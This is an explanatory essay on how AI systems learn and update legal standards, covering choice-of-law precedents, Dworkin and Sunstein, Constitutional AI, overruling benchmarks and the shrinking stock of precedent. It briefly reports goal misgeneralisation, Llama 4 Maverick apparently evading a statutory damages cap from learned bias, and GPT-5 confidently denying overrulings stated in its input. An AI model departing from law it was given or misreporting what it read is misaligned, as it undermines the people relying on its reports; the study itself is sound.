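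In *Selle v. Pierce* (1993), the South Dakota Supreme Court decided which state's law governed a defamation suit. James Selle sat on a Nebraska committee that monitored plans for a radioactive waste site. Harold Pierce, a consultant to the committee, resigned and wrote to his replacement in South Dakota that Selle found it acceptable to "falsify data". He sent a copy to the committee's chair in Nebraska. Both men lived in Nebraska, which forbids punitive damages for defamation, but Selle sued in South Dakota, which allows them. The trial judge chose South Dakota law, and the Supreme Court reversed and chose Nebraska's.

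Both decisions applied the law of the state where the two sides lived, and in both cases the other contacts were spread over more than one state. The candy and the fall were in different places, and people read the letter in two states. The decisions therefore fit two lessons equally well. The obvious one is that the shared home governs, and the narrower one is that the shared home governs when the other contacts are scattered.

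The two readings differ on the car accident from the experiment. In one version, Beatrice Parker and Gary Rodgers both live in Nebraska, but almost everything else happened in Kansas, including the driving, the crash, the car rental and Parker's hospital stay. A lawyer for Rodgers would distinguish the two precedents on this ground, as the lawyer in the experiment's papers did.

Other readings also fit the decisions. The court counted handing out candy as a South Dakota contact, and Pierce apparently wrote the letter in Nebraska, so perhaps the law comes from wherever the defendant acted. Both defendants also got the law they had asked for.

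| Reading | Bus case | Letter case | Crash in Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared home governs | South Dakota | Nebraska | Nebraska, $750,000 |
| The shared home governs if other contacts are scattered; otherwise the state where they are concentrated | South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas, $250,000 |
| The state where the defendant acted governs | South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas, $250,000 |
| The defendant chooses | South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas, $250,000 |
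| *Actual decision* | South Dakota | Nebraska | none |

### Why more of the same cases would not help

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows why the two decisions cannot separate these readings. For any two readings A and B,

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(decisions | A) / P(decisions | B)

where P(decisions | A) is the probability of the actual decisions if A is right. Each reading in the table predicts both decisions with certainty, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay where they were. Someone who began by thinking the shared-home reading three times as likely as the scattered-contacts reading would end up thinking the same. A hundred more bus accidents like Chambers's would change nothing.

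Language models do not perform this calculation, but the same limit applies to them. The two results cannot determine which reading a model adopts, so the choice must come from something else, such as its earlier training or a tendency toward simple patterns. "The shared home governs" is shorter than the rival reading, but that is not a legal reason to adopt it.

AI researchers call a similar problem goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it in use. Nay cites work on this problem and quotes one natural remedy, which is to include more situations in training. For a legal standard, though, a new situation helps only if it comes with the right answer. Unless the developer supplies that answer, more adjudication is needed to establish what the standard means, so somebody has to be hurt where the contacts are concentrated,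 sue, and get a ruling.

### Do the opinions settle it?

A model given the opinions as well as the results would have more evidence, and much of it favours the law of the parties' shared home. In the bus case, the South Dakota Supreme Court reasoned that rules about a careless plaintiff's damages determine who bears a loss, rather than setting rules of the road, and that the parties feel that loss where they live. This reasoning seems to apply just as well to a cap on damages, however concentrated the other contacts are. The court also worded its holding to cover South Dakotans who have an accident in another state, without requiring that the other contacts be scattered.

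But that holding strictly covers only South Dakotans and the law of comparative negligence, and Parker and Rodgers are Nebraskans arguing about a cap. In each case the court also said that the home state had "all of the important contacts", which is harder to say of Nebraska because the driving and the crash were both in Kansas. In the letter case, the South Dakota Supreme Court warned against making "a rigid rule" of the helpful presumption that a person's main reputation is where the person lives.

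A careful developer would look for further cases to separate the readings. *Brazones v. Prothe*, which the South Dakota Supreme Court decided between these two, might help. The court relied on the bus case to apply South Dakota law after an explosion in a storage tank in Iowa. However, as the court described *Brazones* in *Estate of Lindsay v. Moller*, the question was whether the law allowed a lawsuit outside the workers' compensation system, so a lawyer could distinguish it from a dispute about the size of an award.

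Posner and Saran doubt that the standard allows only one answer, partly because the official commentary on the test says only that a shared home is "likely" to be the most significant contact. They quote a judge who applied Kansas law to the Kansas crash. The judge noted that the friends were not married or otherwise specially related, counted the Kansas contacts, and called the shared-home argument "trivial". In an opinion for the same version of the case, GPT-5 cited both the bus case and the letter case and concluded that Nebraska law applied. Posner and Saran found both kinds of decision defensible. For the South Dakota half of the experiment, GPT-5's perfect score therefore measured how reliably it adopted one of the available readings.

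An AI managing Rodgers's finances could set aside enough for the larger award and wait. In the lawsuit, the choice between the readings would move $500,000 from one friend to the other.

### How Dworkin and Sunstein would choose

Judges have to make such choices, and legal philosophers disagree about how they should. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a judge looks for the best justification of past law. According to Caputo, the judge first lists possible principles and discards those that do not fit the important precedents, then asks which of the remaining principles shows the law in its best light as a matter of political morality.

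Dworkin's test of fit is stricter than a statistician's because a candidate reading must state a principle of justice as well as match the decisions. "The defendant chooses" matches both South Dakota decisions but states no principle, so Dworkin's judge would reject it at once. Ordinary training has no such requirement. A model may well reject the same reading because of other things it has learned about law, but not because of the reading's fit to the data.

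The shared-home and scattered-contacts readings both remain possible. The shared-home reading rests on the idea that neighbours should settle their losses under the law they live with and can vote to change. The scattered-contacts reading rests on the idea that a state where nearly everything happened has its own claim to have its law applied. Dworkin's judge would probably prefer the shared-home reading, since the court's point about where a loss is felt does not depend on how scattered the contacts are. A judge who cared more about a state's authority over events on its roads could disagree. Dworkin conceded that a judge's working view of the law is partly "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis".

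The law professor Cass Sunstein distrusts such large principles. In his account, lawyers reason by analogy, comparing the new case with settled ones and extracting a principle no broader than they need. They can then reach what he calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a result without agreeing on the deep reasons for it. One judge might want Nebraska law for Parker and Rodgers out of respect for Nebraska's voters, and another because it is easy to predict. Both could sign an opinion holding that when friends travel together, their home state's law on damages still applies to them. That opinion would not settle which law applies when two Nebraskans who have never met collide in Kansas. Dworkin's judge would want a justification that covered the strangers too.

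Analogy has a well-known weakness, which Sunstein admits. Any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, so someone needs a view about which similarities count. Whether Parker's crash is "like" a fall on a bus passing through Missouri is the question in dispute. In later work Sunstein accepted that analogy needs some theory behind it. His complaint about principles still has force. Caputo reports his example of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Holmes upheld the forced sterilisation of a woman in a state institution. Holmes did use an analogy, to compulsory vaccination, but Sunstein thinks he was really reasoning from the general welfare, a principle too broad to restrain him.

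### The same disagreement in AI training

Caputo argues that AI developers have been rediscovering this dispute. Dworkin's approach resembles Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. Developers write down principles, a model judges which of several answers follows them best, and those judgments train the system. Caputo compares Dworkin's requirement of fit to early training on a mass of text, and his search for the law's best light to later training on principles. The comparison is loose, as Caputo says, because early training does not filter for justice.

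Written principles also have open texture. Anthropic's researchers gave a model little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. This approach worked surprisingly well, but they worried that it "simply leaves the interpretation" to the AI system. The "most significant relationship" test has the same problem. A system told only to apply the test will draw its meaning from training data, and may apply that meaning consistently even though no one chose it.

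Sunstein's approach resembles case-based reasoning, which a team at the University of Washington has been developing. The team took real questions from an online legal advice forum and asked experts which facts would change their view of how an AI should respond, such as whether the users were children. A language model then wrote versions of each question with those facts changed, and members of the public judged the responses. When Caputo wrote, the team had not yet used this method to train a language model, so its benefits were still a prediction. Caputo has since begun working with the team. Caputo's main criticism, which Sunstein also faced, is that somebody has to say which differences matter, and here a few experts had done so at the start.

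Caputo proposes that people debate principles and then judge generated cases that show what the principles mean. This could expose the difference between the two South Dakota readings. A developer could keep both friends living in Nebraska and place each of four contacts (the driving, the crash, the car rental and the hospital) in either Kansas or Nebraska, which makes 16 versions of the accident. If people switched to Kansas law once enough contacts were in Kansas, they would be using something like the scattered-contacts reading.

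The survey would give a developer the separating examples that the two precedents lack, but the answers would come from the people surveyed, not from a South Dakota court. Those answers may be good for deciding how an assistant should behave when the law doesn't cover a situation, which is closer to Caputo's purpose, but Parker could not learn from them what South Dakota law entitles her to.

### Standards that lower courts may not turn into rules

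If a model always applied "the shared home governs," it would turn a standard into a rule, as courts do when they build up precedents. But higher courts sometimes forbid this. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) collects examples in which the US Supreme Court announced a standard and barred lower courts from breaking it down into sub-rules.

Police may search a car if there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), Florida's highest court had held that a drug-sniffing dog's alert was not enough unless the prosecution produced the dog's training and certification records, an explanation of them, the dog's record in the field, and evidence about the handler's experience. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It objected to using a "strict evidentiary checklist" at all, because strong evidence on one point could make up for a gap on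 another. It told judges to consider all the facts with common sense.

Coenen calls a standard permissive if lower courts may make sub-rules under it, and mandatory if they may not. Mandatory standards keep decisions close to the facts of each case, but they can stop the law from developing, because lower courts cannot try out more specific tests for the Supreme Court to learn from. Coenen therefore thinks lower courts should assume they may make sub-rules unless the Supreme Court has clearly told them not to.

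A hand-written program that required every item on Florida's list would have the defect that the Supreme Court condemned, but a learned standard might not. For example, a model might subtract two points for missing field records, add three for excellent results in controlled tests, and approve a search if the total is above zero. This would let one strength outweigh one weakness, as *Harris* requires. But training would have fixed those weights for every future search, including one where the handler tapped on the car door just before the dog reacted. A large language model could at least take that fact into account. Coenen's article on judges does not address whether doing so amounts to judging the whole situation or to applying a very long checklist that nobody can read.

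Mandatory standards are also harder to learn, because lower courts are not allowed to write sub-rules under them. Their opinions therefore give a model fewer explicit tests to learn from, and the model has to rely more on lists of facts and results, the kind of evidence that left four readings possible in South Dakota.

The prohibition applies to courts. A police department may still adopt Florida's checklist for its own dogs and refuse to search unless it has every record listed, and an AI system may follow a rule stricter than the standard. But a judge who used that checklist to decide whether a search was legal would repeat the Florida court's mistake.

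## How a learned standard keeps up with changes in the law

When the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Florida's checklist for drug-sniffing dogs in 2013, any opinion that had relied on the checklist became a poor guide to the law. A model trained on such opinions would have kept checking for a dog's field records until someone changed the model, its instructions or the documents it worked from. That person would first have had to notice the change in the law and work out what it meant.

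### How courts, legislatures and agencies change a standard

A court can distinguish a precedent or overrule it. Suppose the South Dakota Supreme Court heard the version of the crash involving Beatrice Parker and Gary Rodgers in which both friends live in Nebraska and nearly everything else happened in Kansas. The court could distinguish its bus case, where it applied the law of the parties' shared home, because the candy and the fall in that case were in different states. The bus case would remain good law, but if later opinions repeated the distinction, they would narrow the precedent, so that the law of the shared home would apply only when the other contacts were spread across states. Or the court could overrule the bus case and go back to applying the law of the place of the accident.

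Any court can distinguish a precedent, but only the court that set it or a higher court can overrule it. Lower federal courts must follow a Supreme Court decision until the Supreme Court overrules it, even if they expect it to do so soon.

Overruling is rare. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) uses a list of 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later majority expressly overruled the earlier decision. Of these, 154 date from 1954 to 2025, or about two a year. Judges routinely distinguish precedents, however, and no single word marks the point at which repeated distinguishing has changed the standard.

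The Supreme Court can overrule itself quickly. In 1987 it barred juries in death penalty cases from hearing how a murder had affected the victim's family. It extended the ban in 1989, then overruled both decisions in 1991, in *Payne v. Tennessee*. Caputo quotes the Court's 2022 abortion decision, which describes following precedent as a "norm but not an inexorable command".

Legislatures can amend or repeal a statute, and agencies can issue new regulations or guidance. Courts can also strike down a statute that conflicts with a constitution, for example because it is too vague to tell people what it forbids. A new statute usually applies only to what people do after it takes effect, while a court's new reading of a statute usually applies to the past conduct in the case before it. A system may therefore need to store both the old law and the new, and to identify which one applies to conduct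 on a given date.

### The end of the Kansas cap

In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap on damages for pain and suffering. According to Posner and Saran, it held that setting damages is a core function of the jury, so the cap violated the right to a jury trial. In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, run in 2017 and 2018, federal judges had already applied the cap less often than the law required.

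This shows that judges can depart from a law before it ends, but not that their departures caused its end. The judges were deciding an invented case about which state's law applied, not whether the cap was constitutional, and Klerman and Spamann did not publish the results until 2024. The judges and the Kansas court may both have disliked caps, as courts in several other states did, but this is only a guess.

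Posner and Saran ran their version in 2025 with the original case papers, which still described the cap as law. To check whether GPT-5 had learned of the 2019 ruling in training, they gave it the papers and asked whether Kansas had a cap. The answer was yes every time. They also asked it to continue the 2019 decision from its opening, which it could not do.

This was good for the experiment, because later law had not leaked into the answers, but it would be a serious fault in a system in real use. GPT-5 repeated law that was six years out of date because the documents it was given contained it. The model may only have been answering from those documents, so the check does not establish what it would have said without them.

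The ruling also changed what Parker would receive without changing either court's test for choosing a state's law. If she crashed in Kansas today and sued in Wyoming, Kansas law would still apply, but she would receive $750,000 instead of $250,000. A system that applied the test correctly but relied on Kansas law from before the ruling could be wrong by $500,000.

### Retraining the model

The most direct way to update a learned standard is to retrain it. The developer adds the new decisions to the training data, corrects the old examples they affect, and repeats the training and testing. The developer therefore decides whether the law has changed and when a change is worth the expense of retraining. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) cites a proposal by the law professor Eugene Volokh to replace AI judges every three years. On that schedule, a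 model could go almost three years without reflecting a ruling issued just after its training ended.

Even a retrained model may not learn the change, because old decisions outnumber new ones. Suppose the data contain 40 decisions that read "fraud" narrowly and one Supreme Court decision that reads it broadly. A lawyer knows that the Supreme Court decision overrides the other 40. A model that only matches outcomes, and has no information about which courts outrank others, would give the broad reading a 1 in 41 chance. If courts then added ten decisions a year under the new reading, broad decisions would take almost four years to outnumber narrow ones.

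Deleting all 40 old decisions would discard some that are still good examples, because an adviser who told outright lies would lose under either reading of the law. A court may also reject an earlier decision on one point and leave the rest intact, so somebody has to reread all 40. A language model trained on full opinions has an advantage because it can learn from the passage where a court announces the change, but the old doctrine will appear in its training data far more often than the new.

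### Looking up the law at the time of use

A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and update the legal texts it is given. Kolt and colleagues suggest regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law. Before acting, a system would work out which jurisdiction's law applies, search the database, add the relevant texts to its prompt and apply them. The system can apply a new judgment as soon as someone adds it to the database, perhaps within a day.

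In this arrangement the database's editors are the first to decide that the law has changed. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, explains that lawyers have to check that a case is still "good law" before citing it, and they already depend on such editors to do this. But a search program that looks for cases with similar facts may find an old precedent and miss the decision that overruled it, which may have arisen from quite different facts. Even if the program finds both, the model still has to identify that one overruled the other.

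Zhang and colleagues tested that last step by giving five models the full text of each overruling decision, typically more than 17,000 words, and asking three questions. The first was which case or cases the decision had overruled, and they counted an answer as correct only if it named all of them. In the second, they named the earlier case and asked whether the decision had overruled it. In the third, they reversed the two and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

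| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Some wrong answers to the first question were incomplete, for example naming only one of the two cases that *Payne* overruled. Others named a case that the opinion discussed but did not overrule. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered a question about a 1914 decision with a case from 1925.

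On the second question, the two strongest models failed in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times out of 236, but 100 of its 105 definite answers were right. GPT-5 almost always gave a definite answer and was wrong 55 times, each time denying an overruling that was announced in the text it was given. Gemini's failure is much safer for an AI system checking its own plans, because "unknown" gives the system a reason to ask a person, while a false "no" leads it to rely on an overruled precedent.

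The right answer to the second question was always yes, so the test cannot measure how often a model would wrongly say that a valid precedent had been overruled. That error would also make a learned standard inaccurate. An earlier study, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), did include questions with a false premise, which asked for the year in which a court had overruled a case that was still good law.

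GPT-5 did better on recent law than on older law. It named every overruled case for 82 per cent of the decisions since 1954, against 35 per cent for those before 1882, of which there were only 17. Newer models have replaced all five models and probably score higher. The training data may also have covered many of these cases, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would handle a ruling issued last week.

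GPT-5 faithfully followed the outdated Kansas law in Posner and Saran's file, so it would presumably follow a new ruling if someone added it to the file.

### Adding cases to a repository

The University of Washington team's case-based method also keeps the standard outside the model. In this method, members of the public rate answers to variations on real questions. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) started a repository for legal advice by collecting 33 questions and consulting 20 legal experts in six online workshops. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company who sells users' data. The experts thought the right kind of answer depended partly on whether the company operates in states with a privacy law.

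Because the repository is separate from the model, a new entry can take effect at once and would work with any model. But if another state passes a privacy law, the old ratings stay the same until someone asks for new ones. And the raters judge whether an answer suits the person who asked, so their ratings are not evidence that the law has changed.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a way of deciding new cases from a collection of old ones. A program finds the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new case's. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or as inapplicable, much as a judge would distinguish a past case. The decision follows from the cases marked as precedents.

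They tested this method on two tasks, deciding whether to remove comments from three Reddit forums and rating how toxic posts seemed to two groups of people. In four of the five groups, the method matched the group's own decisions more often than written guidelines did, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people applied it and 21 to 33 when a language model did. In the fifth group, a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the difference was not statistically significant.

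After reading the old cases, the human participants also gave a decision of their own, which they could base on anything they liked. In the four groups where the method had worked, these free decisions were not significantly better than those based on guidelines. The improvement came from making the precedents binding, which also makes a standard hard to change.

The method has no equivalent of overruling. Chen and Zhang treat past judgments as reliable, and the only way to set one aside is to find a difference in the facts. When a community changes its mind, the old cases may have the same facts as the new one. A moderator could add a case decided the new way, but it might sit alongside 14 decided the old way, which somebody would have to delete or relabel. Chen and Zhang could not have detected this problem in their experiment, because they shuffled each group's past decisions at random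 before choosing which to use as precedents and which as tests.

### Rewriting rules as agencies do

Agencies often clarify a standard by publishing more specific guidance. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) automated something similar for the written principles that developers use to train AI systems. They adapted 56 principles from an early version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and looked for wording that reasonable interpreters would read differently.

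Their interpreters were a single language model with 12 sets of instructions based on legal methods, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. Each interpreter judged whether an AI's side of a real conversation complied with a principle. If a share p of them said that it did, the disagreement was

H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

This is 0 when all 12 agree, about 0.41 when one dissents, and 1 when they split six to six.

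He and colleagues took the five principles that caused the most disagreement and had a smaller model redraft them. In one version, they gave the smaller model three conversations that had divided the interpreters, and it wrote ten new drafts. The program kept the draft that produced the least disagreement on a set of difficult conversations and repeated this for up to ten rounds. In another, training rewarded the smaller model for drafts that produced agreement and stayed close to the original wording. The researchers then tested the redrafted principles on 5,000 other conversations.

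| Subject | Original wording | Revised wording | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | "respect the right to" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
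| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For threats to humanity, the original figure is equivalent to about one dissenter in every conversation, and the revised figure to one dissenter in every twelve or thirteen conversations.

But the first three revisions turned a duty to do something into a duty not to do something. A soup recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it met the original principle, but it clearly meets the new one. Some of the improvement probably came from such changes. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial shift in meaning, but a lawyer might well see one, because the law usually treats failing to prevent a harm very differently from causing it.

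Here a disagreement score largely determines what a rule should mean. If fraud had been redefined as "making a false statement," interpreters in 1962 would have agreed very closely, but the newsletter publisher would have escaped liability. He et al. acknowledge that consistent interpretations may not match what the rulemaker intended. The SEC took about a year to clarify advisers' duties, but it heard objections to its draft, and identifiable officials chose the final wording.

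The process also responds only to disagreement among the interpreters, so it would not detect a change in the law by itself. If a court overruled a reading that all 12 interpreters shared, they would continue to agree on it until someone told them about the ruling.

### "Automatic" updating and lock-in

Kolt and colleagues count adaptability among the advantages of aligning AI with law. Because lawmakers and judges revise the law anyway, the target for an AI system changes "automatically". But they add that getting frequent changes into AI systems is a technical challenge, and that developers will have to keep both the legal materials and the tests up to date.

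Crootof worries that when courts rely on AI, changing a rule built into software may be as hard as amending a statute, because of inertia, sunk costs and lobbying by those who benefit. It may be even harder, since people can read a statute but may not notice the assumptions built into a program. Crootof therefore thinks such systems will lag behind unless someone requires and funds frequent retraining.

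Letting a human judge override the program is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Courts would reserve overrides for unusual cases, but when social attitudes shift, the program's unfair results become common and stop looking unusual. Judges may also lose the habit of questioning the program. Crootof accepts that a society might sometimes want to lock in a rule, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast, but asks who would choose the rule and notes that profit-seeking firms often make that choice.

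Both positions can be right, because the law can change while the software does not. The technical part of Crootof's 2019 argument has weakened, since a language model can now apply a ruling it reads for the first time. The institutional part has not weakened, because someone still has to pay for the database and decide what goes into it.

The fear of being sued gives a company some reason to update its own AI agents when a court makes a standard stricter, because an outdated system then exposes the company to liability. If a court relaxes the standard, the outdated system is too cautious, and nobody sues over that, so the error could last much longer. For example, a police department that still applied Florida's checklist after 2013 would have passed up some lawful searches without ever losing a case because of it.

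### Following a change and starting one

All these methods help a system follow a change in the law that someone else has made. Making such a change takes authority as well as skill. In one of the opinions that Posner and Saran reproduce, GPT-5 called a Hawaii case that the defendant had cited "distinguishable and not controlling" but gave no reason. Lawyers routinely distinguish cases in their briefs, but only a court can change the law by doing so.

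A system that guides its own conduct can still prepare for a change. Suppose that in 2018 an AI managing Rodgers's finances put the chance that the Kansas Supreme Court would strike down the cap at 70 per cent. If Kansas law governed his case, the expected award was

0.7 × $750,000 + 0.3 × $250,000 = $600,000

Setting aside that much, or the full $750,000, would have been prudent and would not have affected Parker's rights. But a trial judge who awarded her $750,000 based on the same forecast would have been abolishing the cap without authority.

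Posner and Saran suggest that judges may help the formal law develop by departing from it. If so, a machine that never departs from it would remove a source of change. But such a machine would not have made the Kansas cap permanent. The Kansas court relied on the right to a jury trial, which is also part of the stated law, so even a strict formalist could have reached the same result if a litigant had raised the argument and the court had the power to act on it.

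A model can also depart from the law when nobody wants it to. Llama 4 Maverick tended to avoid the cap much as the judges did, and Posner and Saran suggest that it may have picked up a general bias against caps from its training data. If a court used such a model widely, the model could weaken a statute across thousands of cases before anyone had argued that the statute should be abandoned.

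## What happens to precedent when fewer disputes reach court

Every method of updating a learned standard relies on courts to keep deciding cases. Casey and Niblett warned that new decisions would run out if algorithms took over from judges. The number of decisions could also fall while every court stayed open, because people who can get a cheap and confident answer from a model have less reason to sue.

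### Who benefits from a judgment

The parties to the 1963 advisers' case paid their lawyers through three levels of court, and taxpayers paid for the judges. Since then, any adviser in the United States has been able to look up whether to disclose a stake in a recommended share. Economists call such a ruling a public good because one adviser can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can charge for its use.

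Landes and Posner (1976) point out in *Legal Precedent* that someone whose case becomes an important precedent receives no royalty when later courts rely on it. (This is Richard Posner, not Eric Posner, who tested GPT-5.) To most litigants, they write, the precedent is "a worthless by-product of dispute resolution". The exceptions are parties who expect the same issue to come up again, such as a government agency or a railway that is often sued. The SEC was in that position in 1963 because it had a whole industry to police.

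Suppose that settling would save two parties $60,000 between them, while a judgment would save 10,000 other people $500 each on legal advice, or $5 million in total. The parties will settle because they would receive none of the $5 million, and the other people will have to pay for the advice.

Landes and Posner considered a scheme to pay litigants for precedents, as radio stations pay songwriters. They also noted that taxpayers already subsidise litigation by funding the courts. Arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles the dispute, costs the parties less partly because it creates no precedent. Landes and Posner thought this might justify subsidising lawsuits, or even taxing arbitration, to stop too many disputes from leaving the courts.

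In their account, precedents are worth more when more people use them. AI systems that consult judgments before acting would add an enormous number of users. Learned standards could therefore make each new judgment more valuable while giving people less reason to seek one.

### A stock that loses value

Landes and Posner treat the precedents in an area of law as a capital stock, like the machines in a factory. The stock provides information about what the law allows, and courts add to it by deciding cases. Precedents lose value as circumstances change, not from use. A ruling about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons is less useful once people drive cars. New statutes and new judges can also reduce the value of old decisions.

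In its simplest form, the model is

S<sub>next year</sub> = (1 − d) × S<sub>this year</sub> + I

where S is the stock, d is the share of its value lost each year, and I is the number of new decisions. The stock stops changing when the yearly loss, dS, equals I, which happens at S = I/d. If d is 5 per cent and courts make 100 new decisions a year, the stock settles at 2,000.

Now suppose new decisions fall to 20 a year. In the first year the stock loses 100 and gains 20, leaving 1,920. After ten years it is about 1,360, and it eventually approaches 400. These figures are only illustrative, and every new decision counts equally in them.

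The stock of precedent has shrunk by a third, but the part that deals with recent conditions has shrunk by four-fifths. Before the fall, about 800 of the 2,000 decisions came from the previous ten years. Ten years after it, only about 160 do.

Landes and Posner estimated d from 658 federal appeals court decisions from 1974 and 1975, about one in ten, by recording the age of the cases they cited. Judges might cite few cases from a given year because courts wrote few opinions that year, so Landes and Posner divided the citations by the number of opinions. The rate at which this ratio falls with age gives d. For example, if courts wrote equally many opinions in 1960 and 1970, and judges now cite the 1970 opinions 100 times and the 1960 ones 65 times, the loss is about 4 per cent a year.

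They estimated overall rates of 4.2 per cent a year for appeals court precedents and 3.8 per cent for Supreme Court precedents, though the rates varied a good deal by subject. The last column below shows the simple model's results for some of their appeals court rates, starting from a stable stock.

| Area of law | Estimated loss per year | Stock left ten years after new decisions fall by four-fifths |
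|---|---|---|
| Patents | 3.3% | 77% |
| All areas | 4.2% | 72% |
| Tax | 5.2% | 67% |
| Labour | 11.8% | 43% |
| Civil rights | 33.1% | 21% |

The civil rights figure comes from only 43 cases, at a time when the number of new civil rights precedents was growing by about 16 per cent a year, so it is a poor guide to other periods.

Later research suggests that precedents lose value faster than 3.8 per cent a year. Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of US Supreme Court Precedent*, measured how often courts cite a Supreme Court case as it ages. Between a case's first and twentieth years, citations fell by about 81 per cent in the Supreme Court and 85 per cent in the appeals courts. At a steady 3.8 per cent a year, they would have fallen by only about half. The newer figures imply a rate of 8 to 10 per cent, at which the stock in the example would roughly halve in ten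 years. If AI also changed the economy enough to make old rulings obsolete faster, d would rise while the value of I was falling.

Landes and Posner acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure of a precedent's value. A precedent could be so clear that it prevents every dispute it covers, so no court would need to cite it. They thought such precedents were probably rare, but these might become more common if AI systems followed judgments without anyone going to court. Some very useful decisions would then appear nearly worthless when measured by citations.

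### Would a shortage correct itself?

Landes and Posner also give a reason for optimism. When precedents are scarce, it is hard to predict what a court will do, so the two sides to a dispute are more likely to disagree about their chances and go to trial, which produces new precedents. They think this is how English and American law could rely on unpaid litigants for new precedents for almost a thousand years.

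Their data fit this account. Across 21 combinations of court and subject, a 10 per cent higher rate of loss went with about 7 per cent more new precedents relative to the stock. But they had used the same rates of loss to calculate the stock, and when a stock is stable, the ratio of new precedents to stock must equal the rate of loss. They judged the resulting distortion to be minor, but the test is still weak evidence that shortages cause litigation.

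The correction also depends on the parties disagreeing about their chances, which a shared model could prevent. In Klerman and Lee's close case, the parties went to trial because their estimates of the plaintiff's chances were so far apart. If both had accepted the same model's estimate, they would have settled, even if no court had ever decided the legal question. The model's answers could be consistent even on an unsettled question, as Claude 3.5's were on the divided appeals.

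A model can't tell the parties whether a traffic light was red, so they may still go to trial over the facts. Landes and Posner note that trials about facts alone add little to the stock of precedent, because they reveal little about the content of the law. Learned standards might therefore keep many of the disputes that create precedents out of court, while many that don't would still go to trial. The effect would be smaller if the two sides used different models, or if each worded its questions to get the answer it wanted.

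### Evidence from settlement and arbitration

Settlement and private arbitration already keep many disputes from reaching a judgment, and they are the closest evidence for what learned standards might do. In *Against Settlement*, Fiss (1984) argued that a court does more than a stranger asked to resolve a quarrel between neighbours. If that were all courts did, a settlement would be as good as a judgment and cheaper. Fiss compared settlement to plea bargaining and argued that "consent is often coerced". A poor plaintiff may be unable to predict the result, need money immediately, or be unable to afford a trial. A chief executive may also settle a lawsuit to hide embarrassing facts from the shareholders.

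Fiss was concerned with more than fairness to the parties. According to Issacharoff and Klonoff in *The Public Value of Settlement*, he was also concerned with cases that require someone to state important social values, a task they say he gives "perhaps disproportionately" to the courts.

A cheap legal model could help a poor plaintiff predict the result, but the plaintiff would still need money for rent during a long lawsuit. If Fiss is right that poverty pushes people to settle, the missing judgments will often be from cases in which a poor person sued a rich organisation. The stock model counts only the number of decisions, so it can't show which kinds of case are missing.

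Arbitration goes further because it can keep a dispute out of court from the start. Resnik (2015) explains in *Diffusing Disputes* that until the mid-1980s, Americans had to arbitrate only if they had consented to it. The Supreme Court then began to enforce arbitration clauses that companies imposed on customers and job applicants.

In *The Day Doctrine Died* (2016), Myriam Gilles considers what would happen if such clauses removed every case in a field from the courts. As Allan Erbsen explains in a review for Jotwell, an online law journal, the arbitrators in this thought experiment apply the existing judge-made law but publish no detailed reasons. The law still determines who wins, but new cases no longer change it. Gilles compares this to musical chairs, where the players are stuck with the chairs as they stand when the music stops.

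Gilles then looked at recent cases in antitrust, consumer protection and employment discrimination. In many of the cases that changed the law, the parties had a contract, so an enforceable arbitration clause could have kept the dispute out of court. This suggests how much legal change depended on access to the courts, but not how much would have been lost, since someone without such a clause might have raised the same question later.

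Erbsen expects the law to keep developing, but more slowly. Some contracts have no arbitration clause, many disputes involve people with no contract, and lawyers can look for test cases. Government agencies may also be able to sue when individuals can't. The advisers' case supports this point, because the SEC brought the suit and an arbitration clause in the newsletter's subscriptions would not have bound the agency.

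Few studies have measured the effect on precedent. Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler (2018), in *The Hollowed Out Common Law*, studied disputes over consumer contracts, mostly electronic ones. By 2015 federal courts were deciding the vast majority of disputes about whether the parties had formed a contract, and state common law in this area had "all but disappeared". Their full article (2020) reports that courts now tend to follow one or a few influential decisions, usually from a federal appeals court, whichever state's law applies. They measured a shift from state to federal courts, but they only suspect that arbitration clauses have reduced the number of cases and held back the development of the law.

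That shift still shows what can happen when few courts add to an area of law. Contract law is mostly state law, and federal judges have to predict it when it is unclear. Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler found that state high courts also follow influential federal decisions, so a federal judge's prediction of state law can become state law.

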